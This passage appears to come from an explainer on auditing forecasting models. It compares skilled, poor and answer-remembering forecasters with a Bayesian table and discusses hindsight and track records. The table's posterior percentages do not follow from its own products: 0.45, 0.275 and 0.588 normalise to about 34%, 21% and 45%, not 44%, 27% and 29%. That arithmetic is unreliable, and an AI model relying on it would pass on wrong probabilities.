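| **Skilled** | 40% | 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 | 44% |
| **Poor** | 40% | 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.275 | 27% |
| **Remembers the answer** | 20% | 0.98 × 0.60 = 0.588 | 29% |

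The probability that the model is skilled has barely risen, while the probability that it remembered the outcome has risen more. An auditor who already knows the outcome may learn nothing from the rationale. Suppose hindsight makes 70% of rationales for correct forecasts look good, regardless of who wrote them. The probability of skill then rises only to 42%, the same as it would from the correct answer alone.

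A longer record helps separate skill from luck. The skilled forecaster is about 5.5 times as likely as the poor one to get 15 out of 20 questions right. But a poor forecaster that remembers half of the outcomes would be right 76.5% of the time, or about 15 times out of 20.
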